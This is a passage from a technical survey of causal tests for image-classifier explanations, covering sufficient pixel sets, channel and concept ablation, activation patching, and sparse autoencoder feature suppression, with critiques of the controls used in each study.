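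*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) defines a minimal sufficient set as a set of pixels that yields the original class when the network is given only those pixels, and that no longer does so if any pixel is removed. A pixel's "sufficient responsibility" is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that contains it. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) gives a simple version for larger parts of the image. A part that is sufficient by itself scores 1, and if the smallest sufficient set has five parts, each of those parts scores 1/5.

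The two definitions rank the examples in opposite orders:

| | Responsibility by contingency | Sufficient responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the two dogs | 1/2 | 1 |
| The jay's wing or crest | 1 | 1/2 |

The contingency score is highest for parts that are necessary for the prediction, and the sufficient score is highest for parts that are enough on their own. Readers of a ReX map need to know which score it shows. This isn't always easy to tell, because Chockler and colleagues define the sufficient score but describe part of their algorithm using the contingency rule.

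Under either definition, responsibility depends only on which combinations of parts preserve the predicted class, not on how much evidence each part provides. Halving the left dog's evidence from 9 to 4.5 wouldn't change its score, because each dog's evidence alone would still exceed the rival's 4. The logit drop therefore remains useful alongside responsibility.

### How ReX finds a sufficient region

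There are too many sets of pixels to test them all. Chockler and colleagues prove that even checking whether one given set is minimal and sufficient is co-NP-complete, so a fast method that always works is very unlikely to exist. ReX approximates such a set by cutting the photo into four random rectangles, testing their combinations, and repeatedly subdividing those that preserve the prediction. After 20 runs with different random cuts, it averages each pixel's scores and adds pixels to an empty picture, highest score first, until the original class returns. The resulting region is sufficient, but it may not be minimal.

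In a photo of a bus with a person standing in front of it, ReX found that the rear tyre alone was enough for a ResNet50 to predict "bus". The front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one included. Covering only the rear tyre might not reveal that it is enough on its own.

Chockler and colleagues applied the last step of ReX to other heatmaps, adding pixels in each map's order until the model predicted the original class again. On ImageNet photos with a ResNet50, Grad-CAM needed 4.9% of the photo on average and ReX needed 3.3%. With a vision transformer, Grad-CAM needed 62.8% and ReX 16.9%. The ResNet50 result is encouraging for Grad-CAM, but the experiment had no random blobs as a control. Integrated Gradients needed 40.6% of the photo on the ResNet50, probably in part because its pixels are scattered, which also lowered its scores on insertion curves.

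Redundancy can make a good map look bad on a deletion test, where a lower area under the curve is meant to indicate a better map. ReX found four separate sufficient regions in a photo of a starfish, and the area under the deletion curve was 0.32 of the original confidence. For a photo of a bison with one such region, it was 0.10. The starfish score is higher because the network still recognises the animal after losing one region. Chockler and colleagues conclude that deletion isn't a robust measure of a map's quality. This is a good reason not to compare scores across photos. Comparing a map with a control on the same photo still makes sense, because the redundancy would also affect the score for a random ordering of the pixels.

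Sufficiency tests remove much more of the photo than ordinary region suppression, so the fill matters even more. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which also uses ReX, acknowledges that nearly every masked image the tool creates is outside the training distribution. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show a photo of an ibex for which ReX, with several common fills, returned small areas of background and almost none of the animal. Those areas were sufficient only in combination with a particular fill.

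Chanchal and colleagues switch off the activations that come from covered pixels, layer by layer, so they don't need a fill. The ibex's "sufficient" region then became its head and horns. They also pasted each region onto 100 other backgrounds and counted how often the network still predicted the original class. Across three convolutional networks and four datasets, regions found by deactivation usually passed this test more often than regions found with any fill. Using many backgrounds tests sufficiency much more strongly than using one blank background, and it needs only extra forward passes.

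Their definition of an explanation also requires that changing the region can change the prediction in at least one of the pictures considered. Without such a condition, sufficiency may be trivial. If a network classifies a blank grey square as "maze", no part of a maze photo is needed to get that label, so the minimal sufficient set is empty. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) similarly notes that Halpern's definition of explanation has both necessity and sufficiency clauses.

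### Minimal sets of internal units

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) looks for sufficient evidence among the network's internal units instead of the photo's pixels. The units are the channels of the last feature map in a convolutional network, or the vectors that represent patches of the photo at the start of the last block in a vision transformer. The method looks for a set of units that preserves the predicted class when all other units are set to zero, but would not if any single unit were removed from the set.

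The search uses delta debugging, a procedure for finding which part of an input crashes a program. Suppose there are eight channels and the prediction needs only channels 2 and 4. Zeroing channels 5 to 8 leaves the predicted class unchanged, so the search discards them. Zeroing channels 1 and 2 changes the class, and so does zeroing 3 and 4, so the search moves to single channels. It drops 1 and then 3, and stops when removing either 2 or 4 would change the class. DD-CAM then weights each remaining channel by the logit drop from removing it and sums the weighted channels into a heatmap.

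Khadka and colleagues compared the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photos. Average drop is the confidence lost when only the highlighted area remains, so lower is better. The last two columns show the confidence lost when the highlighted area is masked, so higher is better.

| Type of network | Average drop, DD-CAM | Average drop, Grad-CAM | Loss after masking, DD-CAM | Loss after masking, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
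| Pooled linear head | 13.9% | 15.3% | 0.387 | 0.382 |
| Several dense layers | 16.1% | 19.1% | 0.542 | 0.512 |
| Vision transformer | 8.3% | 78.5% | 0.398 | 0.115 |

DD-CAM's advantage over Grad-CAM is very large for transformers and small for ordinary convolutional networks. On networks with a pooled linear head, masking the highlighted area gives nearly the same results for both methods, and DD-CAM takes about 1.5 seconds per photo compared with 0.02 for Grad-CAM. On 1,000 chest X-rays, DD-CAM's overlap with the areas radiologists had marked was 0.263, against 0.060 for Grad-CAM, but overlap measures agreement with radiologists rather than what the network uses.

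Khadka and colleagues caution that a unit in a minimal set is necessary only for that set to produce the prediction, not for the prediction on the intact photo. The set may not be the smallest possible, and if there are several minimal sets, DD-CAM returns only one. In the example with two dogs, the explanation for a transformer could therefore leave out all the patches for one dog. But a convolutional network's dog channel covers the whole grid, so keeping it would keep both dogs.

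For pooled linear heads, Khadka and colleagues' shortcut of testing each channel once can also leave unnecessary channels in a result they call minimal. They justify the shortcut by noting that channels contribute independently to each logit, but some channels count against the predicted class. Suppose three channels contribute 2, 3 and −4 points to that class's lead, which is therefore 1. Removing either of the first two would flip the prediction, so a single pass keeps both and then drops the third. The lead is now 5, so either remaining channel could be removed. Repeating the pass until it removes no more channels would fix this.

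### A classifier trained with its own mask

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, build the sufficiency test into the classifier. One network looks at the photo and produces a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1. A ResNet-18 then classifies both the original photo $x$ and a masked version,

$$x_{\text{masked}} = M \odot x + (1-M)\odot \text{noise},$$

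where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and the noise has the same mean and spread as the photo. The two networks train together. The training objective rewards correct answers on both versions, similar internal representations of the two, and masks that are smooth and hide part of the image. Without the last requirement, the masks turned almost uniformly white and hid nothing.

On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 70.22% of photos correctly. The new classifier scored 69.76% on intact photos and 68.02% on masked ones. Accuracy dropped more on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny photos, from 75.47% for the ordinary network to 67.04% for the new classifier with masks. When Formby and colleagues moved objects onto unrelated backgrounds, the new classifier with masks scored 59.97%, compared with 57.23% for the ordinary network.

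These masks are sufficient for the masked prediction by construction, since the classifier receives nothing else from the photo. But the average mask keeps about half the image. Hooker and colleagues' retrained ResNet-50 classified most photos correctly from a random tenth of the pixels, so high accuracy from a chosen half isn't very surprising. A classifier trained with random smooth masks of the same size would be a useful control. The mask network also processes the whole photo before masking it, so the shape of the mask could reveal the class, as it did in Rong and colleagues' experiment with masks alone.

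Formby and colleagues say that the masks show features sufficient for a prediction rather than everything that contributed to it. If the masked and unmasked predictions disagree, Formby and colleagues infer that something outside the mask influenced the unmasked one. Agreement doesn't show that nothing outside the mask had an influence, because the hidden half might contain the second dog. The method also requires training a new classifier, so it can't test a Grad-CAM map of an existing one.

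### Whether a masked photo uses the same channels

Even if keeping only the highlighted region restores the original class, the network might have reached that class through different internal features, which is called pathway rerouting. Zhang and McMillan showed an extreme case of this by creating masks purely to score well on the insertion test.

For each share $q$ of the photo to be replaced, they adjusted a soft mask $\alpha$ to minimise

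$$-\,y^c\big(\alpha \odot x + (1-\alpha)\odot R\big) + \beta\,\Big|\sum_p \alpha_p - (1-q)P\Big|,$$

where $R$ is the fill, $P$ is the number of pixels and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term rewards a high logit for the class, and the second makes the mask keep the right amount of the photo. They did this for five values of $q$, with each smaller mask nested inside the next, and averaged the masks into one map.

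The optimised masks had the best insertion scores of any method, 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet50, compared with 0.453 and 0.563 for Grad-CAM, but they were full of tiny fragments. To find out where the scores came from, Zhang and McMillan ran the same optimisation on an entirely black image, targeting each of 999 classes that the network did not already predict for it. VGG16 ended up predicting the target class 94.7% of the time, and ResNet50 97.1%. The image contained no object to reveal, but the fill was a different colour from the black, so the optimisation could create patterns through the choice of which pixels to replace.

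A black image is an odd case, so Zhang and McMillan also measured whether masked versions of real photos depended on the original channels:

1. Run the intact photo and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. In the last feature block, zero the channel whose removal lowers that probability most. Repeat with the remaining channels until the probability is at most half its original value.
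3. Keep the same channels at zero and run the insertion test again.
4. Divide the new insertion score by the original one. The ratio, $\rho$, is the share of the score that survives.

For the optimised masks, $\rho$ was 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50, compared with 0.388 and 0.433 for Grad-CAM. When Zhang and McMillan zeroed equally many random channels in VGG16, about 0.995 of the score remained, so the number of zeroed channels can't explain the drop. This control is fairly easy to pass, because many channels in such a layer may be nearly inactive for a given photo. Choosing random channels from the active ones would be stricter.

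As a rough comparison, the stopping rule means that removing the selected channels leaves the intact photo with at most half of its original probability. The optimised masks kept about 80% of their score, so their score depended on those channels much less than the photo's did. Grad-CAM's masks kept less than half, so their score depended on the channels at least as much as the photo's. The pattern was the same when Zhang and McMillan stopped at a quarter or three quarters of the original probability. On VGG16, the ratios were then 0.246 and 0.522 for Grad-CAM's masks, and 0.726 and 0.852 for the optimised masks.

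Grad-CAM therefore doesn't show the severe failure, at least on these two networks. That makes sense, because Grad-CAM never searches for pixels that raise the score of a masked photo. The evidence is a little weaker for ConvNeXt-Tiny, where the ratio was 0.553 for Grad-CAM and 0.865 for the optimised masks.

Activations can be unusual without the network rerouting its prediction. On VGG16, Integrated Gradients masks produced activations even less similar in direction to the intact photo's than the optimised masks did, but their $\rho$ was 0.357, among the lowest. The scattered dots in these masks disturb the network without giving it another way to reach the class.

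Zhang and McMillan also tried to prevent rerouting by blocking any optimisation step that would push an activation further from its value on the intact photo. Their main version cut the success rate on black images to 0.1% and lowered $\rho$ to 0.360 on VGG16. Its insertion score of 0.512 was still better than Grad-CAM's. A looser version had an unremarkable $\rho$ of 0.424 on VGG16 but still produced the requested class from black images 95.2% of the time, so a low $\rho$ doesn't guarantee that a method avoids rerouting.

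Zhang and McMillan list several other limits. The measure $\rho$ has no pass mark, so it can be used to rank methods but not to certify one. It also depends on choosing channels greedily in one layer, and setting channels to zero may itself create unnatural states. A similar test on a vision transformer, using patches instead of channels, didn't separate the optimised masks from two established heatmap methods. The exploit also worked when the fill was the mean colour, a blur or random plain colours, but they didn't try ROAD's fill, which might make the exploit harder.

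Rerouting could also affect ordinary region suppression, in which the highlighted pixels don't return. If blurring a jay's wing barely changes the logit, other channels may have become active and compensated, making the wing look less important than it was. Covering one of two dogs is probably a simpler case, since both dogs are likely to activate the same channels. The logit alone doesn't show whether the prediction has come to rely on different channels, so an experimenter who gets a surprisingly small drop should check which channels support the prediction before and after suppression.

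### Similar accuracy with different maps

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* tested whether networks that perform equally well rely on the same parts of an image, using networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. The researchers froze six pretrained networks and trained a small add-on for each to predict average human ratings of 1,367 images. They repeated the training ten times per network, with different random starting points and splits of the data.

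Predictions from the best two networks, DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins, correlated with the human ratings at 0.63 and 0.62. Noise in the ratings limits any model to a correlation of about 0.82. Within each network, the Grad-CAM maps were stable across the ten runs, with average correlations of 0.99 for four networks and 0.78 and 0.85 for the other two. Agreement between networks was low to moderate for Grad-CAM maps and near zero on average for maps made by masking small patches and measuring the change in the prediction.

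Some networks also relied on different information. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality had a correlation of 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity well by predicting quality. After the researchers removed the part of the authenticity ratings explained by quality, the two VGG networks' predictions had correlations of 0.01 and 0.03 with the remainder, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four. EfficientNetB3 was slightly less accurate than the VGGs overall, but its predictions reflected something specific to authenticity. The VGG maps were as stable as the most stable of the others, so a map can be stable without being about the property in its label.

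The stability result is also weaker than it sounds, because the frozen networks supplied the same feature maps in every run and only the add-on changed. The researchers acknowledge this and that they didn't run standard sanity checks on the maps. Training the networks from scratch could produce much more variation.

"Similar behaviour" has a weak meaning here too, because two sets of predictions can each have a correlation of 0.63 with the human ratings and still differ a lot from each other. The models' predictions evidently did differ, since averaging them across all 60 models raised the correlation to 0.73. The study shows that networks with similar accuracy can have different maps. Networks with the same outputs on every image could also have different maps, but the study doesn't show that they would.

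The researchers conclude that a map from one successful network is weak evidence about the cues that people use. This is convincing, but it isn't an argument against using a map to study the network that produced it. Different networks may use different parts of a photo, and each map could be accurate about its own network.

Region suppression can distinguish some networks that give the same output on intact photos. Suppose one network's logit is the larger of its scores for the two dogs, and another's is its score for the left dog alone. Both give the original photo a logit of 9, but covering the left dog lowers the logit to 8 in the first network and 0 in the second. Two networks could also give the same outputs on every masked photo but compute them differently, in which case only an intervention inside the networks would reveal the difference.

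## Interventions on channels, concepts and sparse autoencoder features

Region suppression acts on one part of a photo. An experimenter can instead leave the photo unchanged and suppress a feature inside the network, which removes one kind of information wherever it occurs in the photo. The feature may be a single channel, a direction that combines many channels, or one of the thousands that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns.

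The earlier blue jay example had a feature map with four cells and two channels. If the cells are the rows of a table and the channels are its columns, zeroing a cell clears a row and zeroing a channel clears a column. Zeroing the top left cell lowered the logit from 5 to 1. Zeroing the feathers channel instead removes the values 8, 4 and 2 from three cells and lowers the logit from 5 to −2. Zeroing the water channel, which counts against the class, raises the logit from 5 to 8.

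### Zeroing a channel

In a network with a pooled linear head, zeroing channel $k$ of the last feature map lowers the logit by the channel's weight times its average value:

$$\Delta_k = w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^k$$

For other heads, or for channels in earlier layers, the experimenter has to zero the channel and run the rest of the network.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) zeroed channels in a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, that was trained to recognise scenes. Zeroing one channel often barely changed overall accuracy but badly damaged a few classes. Channels were then picked greedily, at each step zeroing whichever one hurt a chosen class most. Zeroing five channels this way lowered the class's accuracy by about 28%, and zeroing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while zeroing a random set barely changed it. A search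 for the most damaging channels will naturally find more damage than a random draw, so the size of the gap is not very informative. The concentration of damage in particular classes is more interesting.

*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) uses these measured effects as the channel weights in a heatmap. This helps when the gradient is close to zero, as in the earlier example of a head that caps the logit.

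Desai and Ramaswamy compared Ablation-CAM with Grad-CAM by keeping the same share of top-ranked pixels for each map and measuring the average loss of confidence, where lower is better. On ResNet-50, which has a pooled linear head, the losses were nearly equal with the top 20% of pixels kept, at 31.0% for Ablation-CAM and 31.7% for Grad-CAM. On VGG-16, which has several dense layers, the losses with the top 30% kept were 38.9% for Ablation-CAM and 43.4% for Grad-CAM. Measuring the effect of each channel therefore improves on the gradient mainly where the head is nonlinear.

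### Zero, the mean or another image

Like a removed region, a suppressed channel needs a replacement value. Zero is the usual choice, but some channels are never near zero. *Circuit Breaking* (2023), a paper on language models, points out that setting such a channel to zero can send a strong and unusual signal to later layers. Mean ablation instead uses the channel's average over many inputs, which is the best guess when its actual value is unknown.

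Zero and mean ablation can move a logit in opposite directions. Suppose a channel with a weight of 2 on the logit always lies between 5 and 7 and averages 6. On a photo where the channel equals 5, setting it to zero lowers the logit by 10, while setting it to 6 raises the logit by 2. Zeroing compares the photo with a state that never occurs, while mean ablation compares it with a state where the channel has its average value. If the channel is already at its average, mean ablation has no effect, even if the network depends on the channel staying there.

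"The mean" is also ambiguous. *Circuit Breaking* averages over the training set, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), also on language models, averages over deliberately altered inputs, separately for each position in the text. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (Gupta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that answers questions about photos, and replaces an object's vectors with the average over all patches of the same photo. This keeps the photo's general character, but in a close-up of a jay the average would still contain a lot of blue.

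Gupta and colleagues tested whether removing the object hurt correct answers more than wrong ones, then repeated the experiment with zeros instead of means. For questions that offer two alternatives, such as whether a chain is black or yellow, the difference was not significant with mean ablation but was with zeroing (p = 0.04). Since they tested several types of question, this one result could be chance, but the choice of replacement would have changed the conclusion.

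*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation, including the kind of component to change, the positions at which to change it, and the replacement value. The phrase "we ablated the feature" therefore leaves out much of what a reader needs to know about the intervention.

The replacement can also come from another image, a technique called activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on both images, copies selected activations from one run into the other, and lets the remaining layers finish. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, use it to make heatmaps for vision transformers. Their method, CAAP, works like this:

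1. Run the transformer on the photo and on a blank image, and save the activations from both.
2. Choose a patch of the photo and its immediate neighbours.
3. Copy their activations into the run on the blank image, from the first layer to about two thirds of the way through the network.
4. Finish the run and record the class score, which becomes the patch's value on the heatmap.
5. Repeat for every patch.

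The choice of layers matters because a transformer's self-attention mixes information between patches. According to Izadi and colleagues, early layers mostly combine patches of the same object, while late ones bring in more of the background. Copying activations up to the last layer would therefore make it harder to tell where the evidence came from.

CAAP outperformed Grad-CAM on both deletion and insertion curves for all four transformers. For CLIP, the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, was 34.4 out of 100 with CAAP and 46.7 with Grad-CAM. For DeiT3, the gap was much smaller, at 31.6 against 31.8. The comparison included no random map. CAAP also moves a patch's whole vector, so it still tests a location rather than a property. Even after the early layers, the vector for a jay's wing may contain information about its head, so a high score doesn't prove that the wing's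 pixels are enough.

### Removing a concept direction

Blue plumage rarely has a channel to itself. More often, many channels each carry a little of it, and researchers look for a direction, a list $v$ with one number per channel, along which activations move when blue is present. If $v$ has length 1, removing the direction from an activation vector $x$ gives

$$x' = x - (x\cdot v)\,v.$$

Zeroing a channel is the special case in which $v$ has a 1 for that channel and zeros everywhere else.

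TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) finds $v$ from examples that people have labelled, such as photos with and without stripes, then uses gradients to measure how sensitive the class score is to movement along $v$. Like Grad-CAM's gradients, this describes the effect of a very small change. Subtracting the whole direction from the activations and running the network again would test the effect of a large change.

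Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, get their directions from text. CLIP is a model that turns both images and phrases into vectors, and it classifies a photo by finding the class name whose vector is most similar. Ozdemir and colleagues took 4,751 phrases, such as "made of metal", that a language model had written for the ImageNet classes. They started from CLIP's vectors for these phrases and adjusted them until they could rebuild CLIP's scores as a sum over concepts:

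$$\text{score}(x,k)=\sum_j c_x^{(j)}\,c_k^{(j)}$$

Here $c_x^{(j)}$ is how strongly the photo matches concept $j$, and $c_k^{(j)}$ is how strongly the class name does. To remove a concept, they subtract its term. On photos from 100 ImageNet classes, they found:

| Concepts removed | Average logit drop | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.031 | 5.9% |
| Top 3 | 0.082 | 9.9% |
| Top 5 | 0.126 | 13.2% |
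| Top 10 | 0.226 | 16.9% |
| 10 random | Close to 0 | 1.4% |

Ozdemir and colleagues subtract concepts' terms from the rebuilt score and change nothing inside CLIP, so their experiment doesn't show that the concepts are "causally used by CLIP for decision making", as they conclude. They rank concepts by the size of these terms, so subtracting the top ten must lower the score more than subtracting ten random ones. Rebuilding the score also changes the predicted class on about 7% of photos, more than removing the most important concept does.

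The table is more useful as evidence of how widely the support for a prediction is spread. After its ten strongest concepts were removed, the rebuilt score still gave the same class for 83% of photos. The concepts overlap heavily, with an average cosine similarity of 0.75 between their directions, so subtracting the term for "blue feathers" would leave the terms for near-synonyms in place. Subtracting the direction from the photo's vector, as in the formula above, would reduce those terms too.

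### How to suppress an SAE feature

An SAE doesn't need a list of phrases, because it learns its directions from the network's own activations. Stevens and colleagues use a standard version with two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature values, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

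$$\hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are learned. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\,S(f(x)),$$

where the first term penalises a bad copy, $S$ penalises having many active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. In the jay experiment, the SAE rewrote vectors of 768 numbers using 24,576 features, most of which are zero for any given patch. The hope is that each active feature then stands for one recognisable thing.

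Suppressing feature $k$ takes six steps:

1. Encode $x$ into feature values and decode them to get the copy $\hat{x}$.
2. Save the reconstruction error, $e=x-\hat{x}$.
3. Set feature $k$ to zero or a low value, and leave the other features alone.
4. Decode the changed list to get $\hat{x}'$.
5. Add the error back, so that $x'=\hat{x}'+e$.
6. Put $x'$ in place of $x$, finish the forward pass, and compare the output with the original.

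For example, suppose two channels have the values $x=(4.3,\,2.8)$, the feature "blue feathers" has a value of 4 and the direction (1, 0.5), and the feature "wing edge" has a value of 1 and the direction (0, 1). Together the features give the copy (4, 3), so the error is (0.3, −0.2). Setting "blue feathers" to zero changes the copy to (0, 1), and adding the error back gives (0.3, 0.8).

The same result comes from subtracting 4 × (1, 0.5) from the original vector. In general, if $d_k$ is the feature's direction in the decoder,

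$$x'=x+(f_k'-f_k)\,d_k.$$

So the procedure only moves the activation along one direction, and the SAE determines that direction and the distance. Any information about blue that the SAE failed to capture is in the error, which step 5 adds back.

Leaving out step 5 would give the network an imperfect copy, which might change the prediction by itself. The reconstruction control tests this by running the network on the unedited copy $\hat{x}$. With the error added back and no feature changed, the output must match the original exactly, and checking this is an easy way to catch bugs.

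The random-feature control needs more care. Most SAE features are zero on any photo, and setting a zero to zero does nothing, so a feature drawn from all 24,576 will almost always have no effect. A fair control uses other features that are active in the same photo and whose removal moves the activation about as far, meaning that $f_k\|d_k\|$ is similar. This is the counterpart of matching the area of a random region. With invented numbers, a full set of controls might look like this:

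| Intervention | Blue jay logit | Logit drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | – |
| Error added back, no feature changed | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Unedited copy, without the error | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| "Blue feathers" set to zero, error added back | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Average of 19 active features of similar size | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Random inactive feature | 9.0 | 0.0 |

The excess drop is 3.4 − 0.5 = 2.9 points. Almost any active feature, including "blue feathers", would have looked important compared with the inactive feature.

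The experimenter also has to decide where to suppress the feature. A transformer has a separate vector for each patch, so the experimenter can remove "blue feathers" from only the patches over the wing or from the entire photo. The edit should cover only the wing if the claim is about the wing's colour, but every patch if the claim is about blue feathers in general, because the tail and head may be blue too.

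### The blue jay and the beach

Stevens and colleagues trained their SAE on the next-to-last layer of a CLIP vision transformer, using ImageNet photos. In the jay experiment, a user selects the patches over the wing, and the software sums each feature's values in those patches, picks the strongest features, and shows other photos in which they are most active. One feature's photos showed similar blue plumage, so Stevens and colleagues interpreted it as "blue feathers". Turning it down changed the answer from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, as described earlier. Random damage is unlikely to change the answer to a similar bird without the blue, so the new answer is better evidence than the change in answer alone.

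In a second experiment, Stevens and colleagues used DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without text, with an added layer that labels every patch of a scene. They found a feature that responds to sand and suppressed it in every patch of a beach photo. The patches previously labeled "sand" changed to "earth, ground" or "water", and the other labels hardly changed. The rest of the photo is a useful control, because an edit that merely disrupted the network would probably have changed the labels there too.

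The evidence is largely qualitative. Stevens and colleagues found these features by browsing with an interactive tool, and they report neither a flip rate nor a random-feature control in their main text. Their examples show that a feature can work this way, but not how often one does, so the claim that SAEs "reliably identify and manipulate" visual features is too strong. A stronger test would be to suppress "blue feathers" in every blue jay photo in a test set, count how many predictions change to birds without blue plumage, and compare that count with the one from suppressing matched active features. The test should also include suppressing "blue feathers" in photos of cardinals, where it should have little effect.

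### Editing the weights instead

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, gives accuracy figures for whole classes, but changes the network permanently rather than its activations on one photo. He fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and trained an SAE on the 512 pooled channel values just before the final layer. To suppress a feature, he reduces the final layer's weights:

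$$w'_{ij}=w_{ij}\cdot\max(0,\;1-\alpha|c_j|)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of channel $j$ for class $i$, $c_j$ is how much that channel contributes to the feature's decoder direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. Changing the minus sign to a plus enhances the feature.

The weight edit has the same effect as multiplying each channel by $1-\alpha|c_j|$ in every photo, so it is not equivalent to suppressing an SAE feature in one image. If the "church" feature is inactive in a photo of a truck, suppressing that feature leaves the photo's activations unchanged. The weight edit still turns down every channel that the church direction uses, including any that help to recognise trucks.

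One of Flovik's test photos contained both a church and a golf ball, and the network classified it as a church. Suppressing the "church" feature changed the prediction to "golf ball", and so did enhancing the "golf ball" feature. On the Imagenette test set, suppressing "church" reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other classes. Ordinary suppression with the same SAE features gave similar results. When Flovik trained ten SAEs from different starting points, the features varied but the effect of the edit was consistent.

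These results show good control over the classifier but less about what it uses, because Flovik chose features from just before the final layer that were each consistently strong on one class. Such a feature is close to the network's output, so it isn't surprising that the network stops predicting the class without it.

The "tower" feature is more informative because it responds to both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly changed accuracy on churches. Flovik suggests that the classifier can also recognise churches by other features, such as steeples and stained glass. That is plausible, but testing it would require suppressing those features together with the "tower" feature.

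Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly when Flovik suppressed the tower feature and fell slightly when he enhanced it. He infers that the network had learned to treat towers as evidence against chain saws. A simpler explanation is that some chain saw photos had a slightly higher logit for "petrol pump" than for "chain saw", and were classified correctly once suppression lowered the "petrol pump" logit. Recording the "chain saw" logit would help decide between these explanations.

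Flovik also calculates how strong the edit must be to reduce a class's logit, excluding its constant term, to zero. This gives every photo a score for how much the prediction relies on the feature. But the prediction changes as soon as another class has a higher logit, which can happen at a much weaker edit. The two edit strengths were close for the ResNet-18 and further apart for a vision transformer.

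### Suppressing whole circuits

Concepts also pass through many layers, so suppressing a feature in one layer may miss the rest. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) look for chains of connected units, called circuits. A unit is a channel in a convolutional network or one number of a hidden vector in a transformer. They start from a unit whose activity on a photo is in the top 1% compared with its values on other images. They zero it and see which units in the next layer fall sharply, then keep those that also tend to respond to the same images. Repeating this layer by layer gives one circuit. A photo of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including ones that seemed to represent sky, flags and a clock.

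Kwon and colleagues tested transformer circuits by zeroing all the circuits' units and measuring accuracy. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen units.

| Network | Original accuracy | Random units zeroed | Circuits zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 76.61% | 77.19% | 58.47% |
| Swin-T | 81.92% | 81.34% | 36.92% |
| CLIP-ViT | 62.19% | 59.75% | 23.78% |
| Average | 73.57% | 72.76% | 39.72% |

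Zeroing the circuits caused an average drop of 33.85 percentage points, compared with 0.81 for random units. Kwon and colleagues also measured logits for 100 photos on four convolutional networks. Zeroing the circuits lowered the logit by an average of 8.6, compared with 2.35 for random units.

These are large effects, but the random units match the circuits in number and not in how active they are, which makes them a weaker comparison. The experiment also removes all of a photo's circuits at once, so it shows that they matter together but not whether an individual circuit, such as the one for flags or sky, matters by itself.

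Kwon and colleagues tested circuits separately on a photo of a schipperke, a small black dog, that a ResNet-50 had labelled "soccer ball". The schipperke logit rose when they zeroed a circuit that responds to soccer balls, and also when they doubled one that responds to schipperkes. This is only one photo, but it links the mistake to a specific concept.

### What the feature really stands for

All these experiments depend on knowing what the suppressed feature represents. A single channel often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers use SAEs to try to separate them. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations and few active features, but neither guarantees that a feature has one meaning. If a feature labelled "blue feathers" also responds to blue painted metal, suppressing it may remove something broader than the colour of the feathers.

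In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted an automated test from work on language models to measure whether SAE features make sense to people. One model captions patches of photos, and a language model uses the captions and a feature's activations to generate a possible description of what the feature represents. A language model then uses that description to predict the feature's activations on other photos, half of them chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

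Chiaburu and colleagues checked this score in a user study and compared it with standard measures, such as how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations and how few features it uses. The standard measures did not correlate with the new score or with one another. An SAE can therefore do well on a standard measure and still have features that nobody can name correctly. The new score also has weaknesses, because it depends on the captions and on how finely the software divides the photo.

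Conversely, one concept may be split across several features. An SAE might have one feature for blue wings, another for blue crests and a third for blue birds seen from a distance. Suppressing only one could leave the prediction unchanged, even if the network relied heavily on colour. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a single concept may spread over several circuits. A small drop after suppressing one feature is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the concept. It makes sense to suppress related features together and compare the effect with that of suppressing a control group of the same size.

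Suppression can also produce activations that no photo would. Zero is a more natural value for an SAE feature than for most channels, because the feature is usually inactive anyway. But the training photos wouldn't have included a jay's wing with every detail intact except its blue, so later layers may react to the unusual combination of features rather than to the missing colour. Values below zero are worse, since the encoder's ReLU never produces them. One could check for this problem by copying the feature's value from a photo of a similar bird without blue plumage and seeing whether the prediction changes in the same way.

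Most labels come from looking at where a feature is active, which can be misleading in a transformer because information moves between patches. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) presents CaFE, a method that traces a feature's activation back through the network to the patches that produced it. One feature in a CLIP transformer was strongest on a patch of bare floor, so someone who looked only at that patch might have labeled it "floor". CaFE traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the photo. The feature responded only when pills appeared together with a frowning face, and Han and colleagues named it "despair".

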